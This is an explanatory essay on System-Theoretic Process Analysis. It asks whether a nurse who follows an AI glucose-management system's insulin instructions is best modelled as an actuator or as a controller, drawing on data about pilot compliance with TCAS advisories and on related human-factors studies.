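# Modeling people who carry out an AI system's instructions: actuator or controller in STPA

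## How STPA describes control, and where a person who follows instructions fits

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, in which safety engineers look for the causes of an accident before it happens. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created it because older methods, such as fault trees, dealt mainly with parts that break. An analyst using STPA looks for inadequate control. A broken part can cause inadequate control, but accidents can also happen when nothing has broken.

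The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for people who use the method, describes how the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs, sensors and software all did what their designers specified. The legs set off false sensor signals as they deployed. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

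Engineers have applied STPA to aircraft and missile defence. Researchers have recently started to apply it to frontier AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

STPA has four steps. First, the analyst identifies the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Third, the analyst asks when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. Fourth, the analyst works out how the unsafe commands could come about and how a safe command could be carried out incorrectly or not at all.

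### The control loop

A control structure consists of loops, and one of the simplest is a thermostat heating a room. The thermostat is the controller, the element that chooses commands. Each command ("heating on" or "heating off") is a control action. The switch that closes the heater's circuit is an actuator, which carries out the command but has no part in choosing it. The room is the controlled process. A thermometer is the sensor, and the reading it sends to the thermostat is feedback. Engineers call the route from the controller to the process, including any actuators, the control path.

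A controller needs a process model and a control algorithm to choose a command. The process model is what the controller believes about the process and its surroundings. In a thermostat, these beliefs are just stored values, mainly the current temperature and the temperature someone has set. The control algorithm is the rule that turns beliefs and inputs into control actions, such as switching the heating on if the room is colder than the setting. A person who controls something has both, which practitioners call a mental model and a way of deciding. Training, procedures and past experience shape these.

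Many accidents begin with a process model that no longer matches the facts. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose captain thought the doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. His decision rule was sound, but the doors were open and no feedback corrected his belief.

In real systems, these loops form a hierarchy. The analyst places whoever has more authority higher in the diagram, draws commands as downward arrows, and draws feedback as upward arrows. Some boxes are therefore both controllers and controlled processes. For example, an airliner's automation commands the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the crew.

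For Leveson and Thomas, control means making decisions to achieve a goal, and it usually comes with authority and some supervision. Air traffic controllers control pilots in this sense. Influence alone is not control. A high temperature signal may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. Similarly, a pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic controllers but does not control them.

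Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave actuators and sensors out of the diagram at first, a convention that matters a good deal for modeling people who follow instructions. A drone pilot's command may pass through a console, an encoder, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver on the aircraft, but the initial diagram only needs to show that the pilot can send the command. Analysts add the actuators in the fourth step.

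### Unsafe control actions

Analysts call a command an unsafe control action (UCA) if giving it in a certain situation would lead to a hazard when conditions around the system are at their worst. Withholding a command counts too, if the situation calls for it. There are four types, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with the automatic brake controller of an airliner:

| Type | Example with the Brake command |
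|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller gives no Brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
| Provided | The controller gives the Brake command during a normal take-off |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller gives the Brake command too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops giving the Brake command before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed |

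The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Many commands also have a quantity, so the analyst must consider too much, too little and the wrong direction, all of which go under "provided". For example, weak braking on landing has its own entry. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete.

A proper UCA statement has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to the hazard. An example is "the brake controller (source) provides (type) the Brake command (control action) during a normal take-off (context)", followed by the hazard's number in brackets. Leveson and Thomas refer to "four parts" a few lines later, evidently by mistake, since Thomas's tutorial slides, *STPA Introduction* (2024), again list five.

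Whether a command is unsafe depends mostly on the context, because no engineer would have put a command into the system if it were unsafe in every context. The analyst must record the actual state of affairs, not what the controller believes. "Provides the Brake command when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a faulty entry because it mixes the unsafe act with one possible cause. The analyst can therefore list what a pilot must not do, or must not omit, without first settling whether the pilot would be deceived, tired or badly trained. Leveson and Thomas write entries for flight crews in the same form as for software, for example that the crew does not power off the brake control unit when the braking system behaves abnormally.

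The analyst then inverts each entry to get a controller constraint, which is a requirement on the controller listed as the source of the UCA. For example, the brake controller must not provide the Brake command during a normal take-off.

Leveson and Thomas keep an entry on the list even if something else would catch the mistake, because STPA is a worst-case method. Beginners often want to strike such entries out. In the airliner, the crew can bypass the automatic controller and brake by hand, but a missing Brake command stays on the list because, in the worst case, the safeguard fails or is not enough, or the crew reacts too late. Leveson and Thomas add that nobody would want a brake controller that fails to brake, however good the backup. Ideally, the analysis also comes before the safeguards, so that engineers can use the list to decide which ones to build.

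The rule is strict, but it determines only which UCAs stay on the list. Engineers can later ask whether the existing safeguard is adequate, and it may well be. At this stage, the analyst may not make favourable assumptions about how capable or quick the people in the system will be. An unsafe instruction therefore remains a UCA of whoever gave it, even if the person receiving it would very probably have refused.

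### Loss scenarios

A UCA describes what must not happen but not why it might. Loss scenarios explain why, and there are two kinds of them.

(a) The analyst asks why a controller would give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one. The controller may have broken down. Its control algorithm may be inadequate. In one of the Handbook's examples, the crew sees a fault indication but leaves the faulty unit on because the operating procedures do not include an instruction to turn it off. The controller's process model may be wrong, as when the measured wheel speed drops to zero for a moment during anti-skid braking and the brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped. Or the controller may have received an unsafe command from another controller above it.

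(b) The analyst asks why a command is not executed, or is executed wrongly, although the controller acted correctly. A wiring error may keep the Brake command from reaching the actuator. The actuator may fail, respond slowly, or follow a conflicting command from elsewhere. It may also act without a command, as when a faulty hydraulic valve applies the brakes during take-off. Sometimes the control path works but the process does not respond, as when the brakes are applied and the aircraft slides on a wet runway. Thomas also includes commands that are "received but ignored", a description that fits a person better than a mechanical part.

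### Commands that people do not follow

A downward arrow in a control structure means that the designers will provide some way for the upper box to send commands to the lower one. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the lower box will obey: "A control structure does not assume obedience". An arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew, for example, does not imply that an instruction will be sent in time, that it will be correct, or that the pilots will comply.

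People should sometimes disregard a command because, in a situation nobody foresaw, following it would cause a loss. Pilots generally must obey air traffic control, but they have final authority over their own aircraft and can disobey when the safety of the flight requires it. In an STPA diagram, air traffic control still counts as controlling them. STPA can therefore represent a person who is under control and also right to disobey, but it has no built-in estimate of how often people will do so.

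The literature is somewhat inconsistent about where to record a command that nobody follows. In the chapter of her 2011 book that introduces STPA, Leveson defines the first type of unsafe control as a case in which a control action required for safety "is not provided or is not followed". This definition groups a controller's failure to issue a command with a recipient's failure to follow it. An earlier chapter of the same book separates the two, listing commands that were "provided but not followed" as a distinct cause of accidents. The 2018 Handbook also separates them, keeping "not provided" among the UCAs and moving non-execution to the second kind of loss scenario, (b). Thomas keeps it there in 2024.

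The later wording seems the better one. A UCA has a source, and the constraint that comes out of it binds that source. Suppose an air traffic controller tells a crew to climb, correctly and in time, and the crew does not climb. Under the 2011 wording this is an entry against the air traffic controller, who has already done what safety required, and turning it round produces a demand that the ground cannot enforce. Under the 2018 wording the analyst looks along the control path and at the crew, which is where the explanation must lie. (Neither wording counts against a pilot who refuses a harmful instruction. The phrase of 2011 covers only commands that are required for safety.)

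### A nurse, an insulin pump and an AI system

Suppose an intensive care unit uses an AI system to manage its patients' blood glucose. The system receives glucose measurements and whatever the staff have entered in the chart. It uses these to calculate an insulin pump rate in units per hour, and shows the bedside nurse an instruction to set the pump to that rate. The nurse sets the pump. Insulin lowers the patient's blood glucose, the next measurement goes back to the AI system, and a new instruction then appears.

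The loss is the patient's death or serious injury. The hazard is blood glucose outside the safe range. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizures or death, and too little leaves it too high. A hospital would have to replace "safe range" with two numbers, since Leveson and Thomas object to hazards that use the word "unsafe" without defining it. "Nurse error" and "pump failure" are possible causes of the hazard and do not belong in its description, because the analyst looks for causes later.

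The instruction is a control action. The AI system selects it to reach a goal, based on feedback, and the unit expects the nurse to carry it out. Because the instruction specifies a quantity, it can be unsafe if it is too high or too low, as well as if it comes late or not at all. The nurse may know things that never reach the AI system. For example, a colleague may have stopped the patient's feed a minute ago and not yet charted it. Without the feed, a rate that was right an hour earlier can be dangerous.

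In the diagram, the AI system is a controller, the patient's blood glucose is the controlled process, the glucose meter is a sensor, and the pump is an actuator just above the patient. Suppose the nurse is a deferring person, someone who normally carries out the AI system's instructions without deciding on each one afresh. The analyst can draw the nurse in two ways. In the actuator model, the nurse is on the control path next to the pump, as one more actuator through which the command passes. In the controller model, the nurse has a separate box containing a process model and a control algorithm, so the AI system commands the nurse and the nurse commands the pump.

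The founding texts contain precedents for modeling a person as either a controller or an actuator. The Handbook treats flight crews as controllers throughout. Leveson calls the pilot the "primary" actuator of the system that warns airliners of an impending collision and advises the pilot to climb or descend. A page later, she adds that an actuator may itself be the controller of a lower process.

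Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. In their example, an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback misses the problem when identifying unsafe control actions (UCAs) but finds it when identifying loss scenarios. This may not hold for the nurse, because UCAs belong to controllers, and actuators are added to the diagram only after the UCAs have been listed. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the nurse is a controller or an actuator before asking when it would be unsafe for the nurse to set the rate on the screen.

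## Treating the person as an actuator

In the actuator model, an instruction reaches the nurse, who carries it out seconds or minutes later. The instruction may get lost or garbled on the way. The nurse may also set a rate that the AI system never specified. The analyst asks about these delays and errors much as they would for a cable or a valve.

STPA allows a person to be treated as an actuator. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, a column in the February issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson (2020) writes that actuators and sensors "may be software, hardware, physical devices, or humans", but she doesn't say how to tell when a person is an actuator. The people in her examples (a pilot, a driver, someone in charge of a weapon) are all controllers, and she complains in the same passage that engineers tend to forget how often controllers are people.

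### From the screen to the pump

Leveson and Thomas list seven ways a command can go wrong on the control path. They had switches, routers and satellites in mind, but each of the seven has a counterpart in bedside care.

| Failure on the control path | The same failure with a nurse and an insulin pump |
|---|---|
| The controller sends the command, but the actuator does not receive it | The instruction appears while the nurse is with another patient, and another window covers it |
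| The actuator receives the command but does not respond | The nurse reads the instruction, an alarm sounds, and the nurse forgets it |
| The actuator responds, but the command does not reach the process | The nurse sets the pump, but the line to the patient is clamped |
| The actuator receives a distorted command | The nurse reads 1.5 units per hour as 15 |
| The actuator receives the right command but responds inadequately | The nurse reads 1.5 and keys in 1.2, or sets the right rate forty minutes late |
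| The actuator responds adequately, but the process receives the command wrongly | The nurse sets the right rate on a pump that holds insulin of the wrong concentration |
| The controller sends no command, but the actuator acts as if it had | The nurse sets a rate that the AI system gave for the patient in the next bed |

Leveson and Thomas also list causes for these failures, but the causes apply to people less consistently. Delays and lost messages carry over directly. "Degradation" over time could be fatigue at the end of a night shift, or training that has gone stale. Loss of power might be a handover during which nobody is at the bedside. Conflicting commands are common in hospitals, where a doctor's instruction may contradict the one on the screen. The Handbook's list also includes "actuator errors or misbehaviors", which means a fault to repair if the actuator is a valve, but could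 mean anything from a slip of the finger to a considered refusal if it is a nurse. An engineer would want to respond to those very differently.

A failure on the control path can also lead the AI system to give a bad instruction later. Leveson and Thomas warn about control algorithms that assume earlier commands took effect, especially where no feedback would show otherwise. Suppose the pump is running at 2 units per hour and the AI system tells the nurse to set it to 3, but a colleague calls the nurse away before the nurse can do so. The next glucose reading is still high. Because the AI system gets no reading from the pump, it calculates as if the patient had received 3 units per hour and hardly responded, and it tells the nurse to set the pump to 5. If the nurse is now back and does so promptly, the patient may get far too much. The instruction to give 5 is a UCA of the AI system, and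 the missed instruction is part of the loss scenario that explains it.

### A formula for delay and compliance

The simplest version of the actuator model needs only two numbers. Let *u*(*s*) be the rate that the AI system asks for at time *s*, and let *a* be the rate at which the pump actually runs. Then:

- *a*(*s* + *t*) = *u*(*s*), with probability *c*
- *a*(*s* + *t*) = *a*(*s*), with probability 1 − *c*

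The person carries out an instruction after a delay *t* with probability *c*, the carry-out rate, which here is the same for safe and unsafe instructions. With probability 1 − *c*, the pump stays at its old rate. If *c* is 1 and *t* is fixed, the person carries out every instruction after the same delay. Some engineers use this version of the model. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which looks for likely failures of aircraft collision-avoidance systems in simulation, gives its pilots "perfect compliance after a fixed delay".

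To carry out an instruction, the nurse must receive it, respond to it, and get the new rate through to the patient. The probability *c* is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the one before succeeded. With invented values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98, *c* is about 0.92. A button that the nurse must press to confirm having seen the instruction can at best raise the 0.99 to 1, which increases *c* by less than one percentage point. If most failures happen after the nurse has read the instruction, the hospital needs a different remedy.

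A fixed *t* is also a simplification. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) simulates drones with pilots on the ground, using fixed delays of 1 second for an automatic response, 4 seconds for a quick human one, and 12 seconds. It also draws delays from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 4 seconds and a long tail of slow responses, where about 1.4% of delays are longer than 12 seconds. That tail matters more than the mean when setting a deadline for an instruction.

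Some instructions have several parts, and a person may carry out only some of them. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) considers collision warnings that tell a pilot to change height, direction and speed at once. It assumes that the pilot complies with each part independently and with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, the pilot does all three only 73% of the time. The same reasoning would apply to an instruction to lower the insulin rate, start glucose and measure again in thirty minutes. A nurse who lowers the rate and measures again but doesn't start glucose has carried out a combination of actions that the AI system did not specify.

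The formula leaves out two rows of the table, the misread instruction and the rate that nobody asked for. To include them, an analyst must add an error in the amount and a rate of unprompted actions. Most of the aviation models below leave these out too.

### The pilot that TCAS was designed around

Aviation has used this kind of model for decades. When Leveson called the pilot an actuator, she had in mind the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a warning system. TCAS issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but it cannot move the controls itself. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) used TCAS as an early example of STPA because the system includes both people and automation, and because a good fault tree already existed for comparison.

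TCAS chooses an advisory by predicting what will happen if the pilot follows it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of the calculation. The software first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation when the aircraft are closest. It then projects several advisories in that direction, from "do not climb" to a fast descent, and picks the weakest one that still gives enough separation (400 feet in its example). Each projection assumes the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates at a constant rate. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) gives this rate as 0.25 *g*, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. At that acceleration, an aircraft in level flight needs about three more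 seconds to reach the usual target of 1,500 feet per minute.

So TCAS uses the formula with *t* = 5 seconds and *c* = 1. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, asks pilots to behave as the formula assumes. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), it expects them to respond within five seconds of the first advisory and within 2.5 seconds of any later one. Because TCAS picks the weakest sufficient advisory, a slower pilot may have less separation than the software predicted.

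Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), measured how much a wrong pilot model can reduce safety. They built several versions of a new collision-avoidance logic that differed only in the pilot each was designed for. One was designed for a pilot who always responds on schedule. Another was designed for a pilot who, in each one-second step, starts to follow the first advisory with probability 1/6, so the average delay is still five seconds. If the advisory changes, this pilot either follows the new one (with probability 1/4) or ignores all advisories for the moment. They then ran these versions and TCAS on half a million simulated encounters and counted near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

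| Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters | Pilots respond on schedule | Pilots respond at random, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Logic designed for a pilot on schedule | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Logic designed for a random delay | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |

The logic designed for the punctual pilot had 142% more near-collisions when the pilots were not punctual. Designing for variable pilots had almost no downside when the pilots were punctual, since the gap between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the error of the estimates. These results strongly support treating *t* as a distribution, although both the pilots and the encounters were simulated. Katz and colleagues trace ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, to work that bases alerts on probabilities instead of fixed rules.

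Delay does more damage when the command keeps changing. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) considers a pilot who lags up to three seconds behind the current advisory. If another aircraft is just above, the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory to climb, passes above the other aircraft, and the system may then reverse its advice and call for a climb. In this analysis, repeated reversals could lead to near-collisions, and penalizing repeated reversals prevented them. Each advisory may be reasonable when the system gives it, and the pilot may follow each one exactly but late.

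### What pilots do

Real pilots do not behave much like the pilot modeled in the TCAS software. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) reports a study in which 64% of responses to advisories were in the right direction but slower or gentler than TCAS specified. In another 23% of cases, the pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction, though some of them may have been avoiding the other aircraft by sight. At most 13% of responses were what the designers had planned on.

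Londner and Moss had much more data, from radar recordings of 80,955 encounters in United States airspace between 2008 and 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. This test is lenient, since the advisory requires 1,500 feet per minute and TCAS allows only five seconds for the pilot to react. Even so, only 56% complied. Earlier studies had found compliance rates of 41% for climbs and 59% for descents in the United States, and 59% overall in Europe.

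Compliance varied widely around the average. Pilots descending to land on parallel runways complied about 4% of the time when TCAS told them to climb because of a nearby aircraft. Complying would have meant abandoning the landing, often with the other aircraft in plain view. When TCAS told pilots on the same kind of approach to descend, the figure was 99.98%. But much of this compliance may be coincidental, because these aircraft were already descending at 500 feet per minute or more and counted as complying even if the pilot ignored TCAS and carried on landing.

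This variation matters for safety even if the average is right. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, once with a compliance rate that depended on the situation and once with a constant rate equal to its average. The estimated collision risk was lower with the constant rate. To see how this can happen, suppose two situations are equally common. If the pilot does nothing, the collision risk is 1% in the first and 10% in the second. If the pilot complies, there is no risk in either. Pilots comply 90% of the time in the first situation and 30% of the time in the second, so the true average risk is 3.55%. An analyst who uses the average compliance rate of 60% for both gets 2.2%.

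Not every refusal is a safety problem. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of advisories in the United States came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet. American crews should normally comply, but they may decline if they think complying would endanger the flight or if they can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. The radar recordings do not show what a crew could see or why it declined, but they do show that *c* depends heavily on what the advisory would require the pilot to do, which is more natural for someone making a decision than for an actuator.

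### Computerized protocols in intensive care

Bedside clinicians who use eProtocol-insulin are real counterparts of the nurse in the running example. Alan Morris and colleagues developed this computerized protocol, which uses a patient's glucose measurements to give clinicians a specific insulin instruction that they can accept or decline. The share of instructions they accept is the obvious estimate of *c* for such a system, though it should be used with some care.

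A clinician can accept an instruction for 1.5 units per hour on the screen and then key 15 into the pump, and the acceptance rate will not reflect the error. As the case of the landing pilots suggests, there is also a problem with instructions to leave the rate unchanged. They require no action, so a clinician who never looked at the screen would still appear to have followed them. Comparing the instructions with the pump's own log, and counting separately those that called for a change, would be more informative.

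### Where the model helps

The actuator model works best when the instruction is right and the problem is in carrying it out. Engineers can use it to turn vague worries about human error into testable requirements.

Timing is the clearest case. If nurses take up to ten minutes to reach the pump, the AI system must calculate a rate that will still be safe in ten minutes, and the instruction should expire after that. Large type, a fixed number of decimal places and a pump that requires confirmation of a tenfold jump would all help with the misread decimal point. For missed instructions, the AI system needs feedback on whether the nurse received the instruction and what the pump is doing now.

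Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer show one way to tell, without asking, whether a person is following an instruction. Their logic uses the aircraft's vertical speed to keep updating the probability that the pilot is following the advisory. In their example, the probability took ten seconds from the start of the pilot's response to reach 95%. Glucose responds to insulin far more slowly than an aircraft responds to its controls. An AI system that inferred the nurse's actions from blood tests would therefore detect a missed instruction very late, so it is much better to take a reading directly from the pump.

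### Carrying out the wrong instruction correctly

In the earlier example, a colleague has stopped the patient's feed but not yet charted the change. The AI system's information still shows the patient as being fed, so it instructs the nurse to give 4 units of insulin per hour. The nurse sees the instruction at once, reads it correctly and sets the pump to 4. The patient's glucose falls dangerously low.

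The command arrived undistorted and on time, and the nurse carried it out exactly, so none of the seven failures in the table occurred. The analyst will still record a UCA, because the AI system gave too high a rate for a patient who was no longer being fed, and engineers can work on that error. But in the actuator model the nurse worked correctly, in the same sense as the pump. This would be true even if the nurse knew the feed had stopped or was standing beside the colleague who stopped it.

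The formula has the same limitation. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 instructions are unsafe. If engineers raise *c* from 0.90 to 0.99, the number of safe instructions that the nurse fails to carry out drops from 99 to about 10, but the number of unsafe ones that reach the patient rises from 9 to 9.9. In this model, the nurse can stop more unsafe instructions only by also missing more safe ones.

If a nurse notices that the feed is off and leaves the pump alone, the table records an actuator that received a command and did not respond. The formula counts this nurse in 1 − *c*, along with the nurse who forgot the instruction when an alarm sounded.

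## Treating the person as a controller

In the controller model, a nurse who notices that the feed is off and leaves the pump alone has made a good decision. The rate the nurse keys into the pump is the nurse's own command, so the list of UCAs includes the nurse's actions, such as "the nurse sets the pump to 4 units per hour when the patient's feed has stopped".

The analyst then has to fill in the nurse's box in the diagram. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, adapts a general template of Thomas's to human controllers. For the nurse, the main entries might look like this:

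| What the analyst fills in | The nurse |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Keep the patient's glucose in the safe range; carry out the AI system's instructions |
| Control actions | Set the pump's rate; pause the pump; start glucose |
| Process model | Whether the feed is running, where glucose is heading, what the AI system knows |
| Control algorithm | Do as instructed unless something is wrong |
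| Feedback | Glucose readings, the pump's display, the look of the patient, what colleagues mention |

Harrington's template also includes the person's current goal, where Thomas's version has the machine's state. A vending machine responds differently to the same button once someone has paid, and people similarly respond differently to the same information depending on what they are trying to achieve. For example, a nurse who wants to clear a backlog of instructions before a handover will read the next one differently from a nurse who is worried about the patient it concerns.

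The first row is easy to fill in carelessly. "Carry out the instructions" and "carry out the instructions after checking them" are different responsibilities, and the hospital's managers may never have decided which one they want.

### What researchers have added to the box

Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) point out in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* that the Handbook gives analysts little guidance on how people perceive and decide. Several of Leveson's students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to supply that guidance.

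Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, lists five things a controller needs: an adequate goal, control algorithm, model of the process, model of the organization, and coordination with other decision-makers. She added the model of the organization. A thermostat doesn't need one, but a person who disagrees with a command needs to know whom to tell, whether that channel works, and whether anyone is likely to change the command. This knowledge matters a great deal for people who follow instructions, because a nurse who spots a problem still has to act on it.

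Stringfellow also combines the two models by treating every human actuator as the controller of a loop one level down. For example, a software engineer who implements requirements is an actuator to the project manager, but the engineer also controls the implementation and may direct junior programmers. In her account, human actuators, unlike valves, must trust and understand their commands, be able to report problems and suggest alternatives, and be free to raise safety concerns without fear of retribution. The controller above them needs a model of how they respond to each command, both normally and under pressure. The AI system in the running example has no such model of the nurse unless somebody builds one.

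Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause to the three that analysts already used for human controllers. One is flawed detection or interpretation of feedback, where the person missed or misread information that was available. The other is the "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is an action that someone's surroundings make possible. If a screen has a large "Accept" button but a nurse has to go through two menus to decline, the design makes accepting much easier. Thornberry reworked an earlier analysis of a proposed aircraft manoeuvre, the In-Trail Procedure, and found further causes and some new unsafe control actions. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, analysed the same manoeuvre using an extension that also covers social and organizational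 influences.

The best-known extension is Engineering for Humans, which France described in a 2017 master's thesis of the same name. France wanted a method that engineers in industry could use and that would help them talk to human factors specialists. Phillips and colleagues summarize it as three questions: how did the operator choose the action, what did they know or believe about the system, and how did they come to believe it? The analyst uses the answers to explain why an unsafe action could have seemed appropriate at the time.

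The conference paper *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the method to pilots controlling an aircraft's pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applied it to the aircraft's safety pilot.

### A driver who does not brake

An early worked example is *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides that engineers at General Motors prepared with Thomas and France. It analyses a car that can park itself while the driver watches. One UCA is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer doesn't react to an obstacle. Green and colleagues explain this UCA in four steps.

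1. They ask what the driver needs to know. There are three variables: whether the parking system is on, whether the computer is reacting appropriately, and whether there is an obstacle in the car's path.
2. They make each belief wrong in turn. The driver thinks the system is on when it is off, or expects the computer to brake, or sees the obstacle but doesn't realize that the car will hit it.
3. They ask how the driver came to hold the wrong belief. For example, the system switched itself off and the driver didn't notice, or noticed but didn't understand what the change meant.
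4. They assume that the driver has all three facts right and still doesn't brake. The driver may not know that the brake works while the system is on, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act.

The first wrong belief does not quite fit the UCA's condition "when auto-parking", because a car whose parking system is off is no longer parking itself. One later slide omits the condition, which solves the problem.

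The fourth step is the most useful one for modeling people who follow instructions. An engineer who traces every mistake to a false belief about the situation will keep improving the display, but a clearer view of the obstacle would not help any of the drivers in that step. Nurses can make similar mistakes even when they know that the feed is off. One might think the hospital doesn't allow nurses to decline an instruction, another might leave the pump running while she finds a doctor, and a third might wait for the AI system to correct itself.

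Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who realizes that they don't know, and who may therefore look. Similarly, a nurse who thinks "I don't know whether the system has been told about the feed" is in a much better position than one who has never thought about it.

They repeated the analysis for four versions of the parking system, each of which automates more of the task:

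| What the car does | Driver's UCAs | Computer's UCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 |
| Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 |
| Steers, brakes, shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 |
| Does all of this and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 |

The counts depend on how finely the analysts divide the contexts, so small differences mean little. But the driver's list hardly changes as the computer takes over the driving. In the controller model, automating a task does not by itself relieve the person of responsibility for it.

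The car acts on its own and the driver has to step in when it acts unsafely, whereas an unsafe insulin rate reaches the patient only if the nurse sets it. The same four steps work for both, but the driver's typical UCA is failing to step in, while the nurse's is setting the unsafe rate.

### What a deferring person has to know

A person who follows instructions needs a process model with at least four parts.

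The first is the state of the process: the patient's glucose, which way it is moving, and whether the feed is running. The second is how reliable the AI system is in this case. Its average record is a poor guide, because a system that is right 99% of the time may be wrong nearly every time a feed has stopped without anyone charting it. To judge its reliability in this case, the nurse has to know what information the AI system used.

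The third is whether the nurse may refuse, and the fourth is what would happen if the nurse did. Refusing may cause a delay for the patient, lead to an awkward phone call, or leave a mark on the nurse's record. The third and fourth both belong in Stringfellow's model of the organization, and an analyst who describes only the patient and the machine will leave them out.

A small calculation shows how the four fit together. Let *p* be the nurse's estimate of the probability that the instruction is unsafe. Let *L* be the harm from carrying out an unsafe instruction, *D* the harm from refusing a safe one, and *k* the cost of refusing to the nurse personally, all in the same units. Carrying out the instruction has an expected cost of *pL*. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D* + *k*. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

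*p* > (*D* + *k*) / (*L* + *D*)

With invented values of 100 for *L* and 5 for *D*, a nurse who can refuse without personal consequences should do so once *p* exceeds about 5%. If *k* is 20, the threshold rises to about 24%. If *k* is 100, it reaches 100%, and the nurse would go ahead even when certain that the instruction was unsafe. Nobody does this calculation at a bedside, and few nurses would want to weigh a patient's injury against their own trouble. But it shows that two nurses with the same skill and information can reasonably behave differently if their hospitals treat refusals differently.

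Each part of the process model also needs feedback to keep it accurate. Glucose readings provide feedback for the first part. In the running example, nothing provides it for the second, because the screen shows a rate but not the assumptions behind it. Nurses probably learn the third and fourth from what happened the last time a colleague refused.

### Do as instructed unless X

A deferring person's control algorithm is roughly "do as instructed unless X". Harrington uses Jens Rasmussen's common classification of human behaviour, in which people act by practised skill, by rule, or by reasoning from what they know. A deferring nurse mostly acts by rule, setting the pump when an instruction appears. X is whatever makes the nurse stop and reason about the patient. Harrington notes that people find it hard to tell when to abandon a rule, partly because they pay more attention to information that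 confirms what they already think.

Sometimes there are official rules for when a person may decline an instruction, such as the exceptions that let American pilots decline a TCAS advisory. The rules people use in practice may be quite different.

Phillips and colleagues studied a busy Dutch port where road signs tell truck drivers to go to a holding area when their terminal has closed. Many drivers ignore the signs and drive to the terminal anyway, where they can block the road. The analysis produced 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios to explain them. Drivers may think they can still get in before the terminal closes, or remember being able to queue outside. Other drivers may have told them to ignore the diversion, or the signs may have been wrong before. If this is right, the drivers' rule is something like "follow the sign unless you would deliver sooner by ignoring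 it", and that exception has nothing to do with safety. These explanations are informed guesses, because the researchers had interviewed two representatives of the port's management but had not yet interviewed the drivers.

One likely reason for hospital staff to question an instruction is that it looks odd. Harrington's prompts for analysts include a person who has rarely received a particular command and waits for confirmation, and one who doesn't check the state of the system because the command is routine. An instruction for 40 units per hour would probably make most nurses stop. But an instruction for 4 units might be ordinary on that ward and dangerous only for a patient whose feed has stopped, so a nurse who questions only odd instructions would let it through.

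Another plausible X can't work in the running example. If the nurse declines any instruction that conflicts with the chart, the nurse won't decline this one, because the AI system calculated the rate from the same chart, which still shows the feed as running. Harrington also has a prompt for this case, in which a person treats two sources as independent although an error in one is also an error in the other.

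An analyst can measure how well a person filters out unsafe instructions by comparing the carry-out rates for safe and unsafe ones. Suppose again that 10 of every 1,000 instructions are unsafe. If a nurse declines 6 of these and 20 of the 990 safe ones, the carry-out rates are 40% for unsafe instructions and about 98% for safe ones. The difference, about 58 percentage points, is the nurse's selectivity. If the selectivity is zero, the nurse declines safe and unsafe instructions at the same rate, however much thought goes into each decision.

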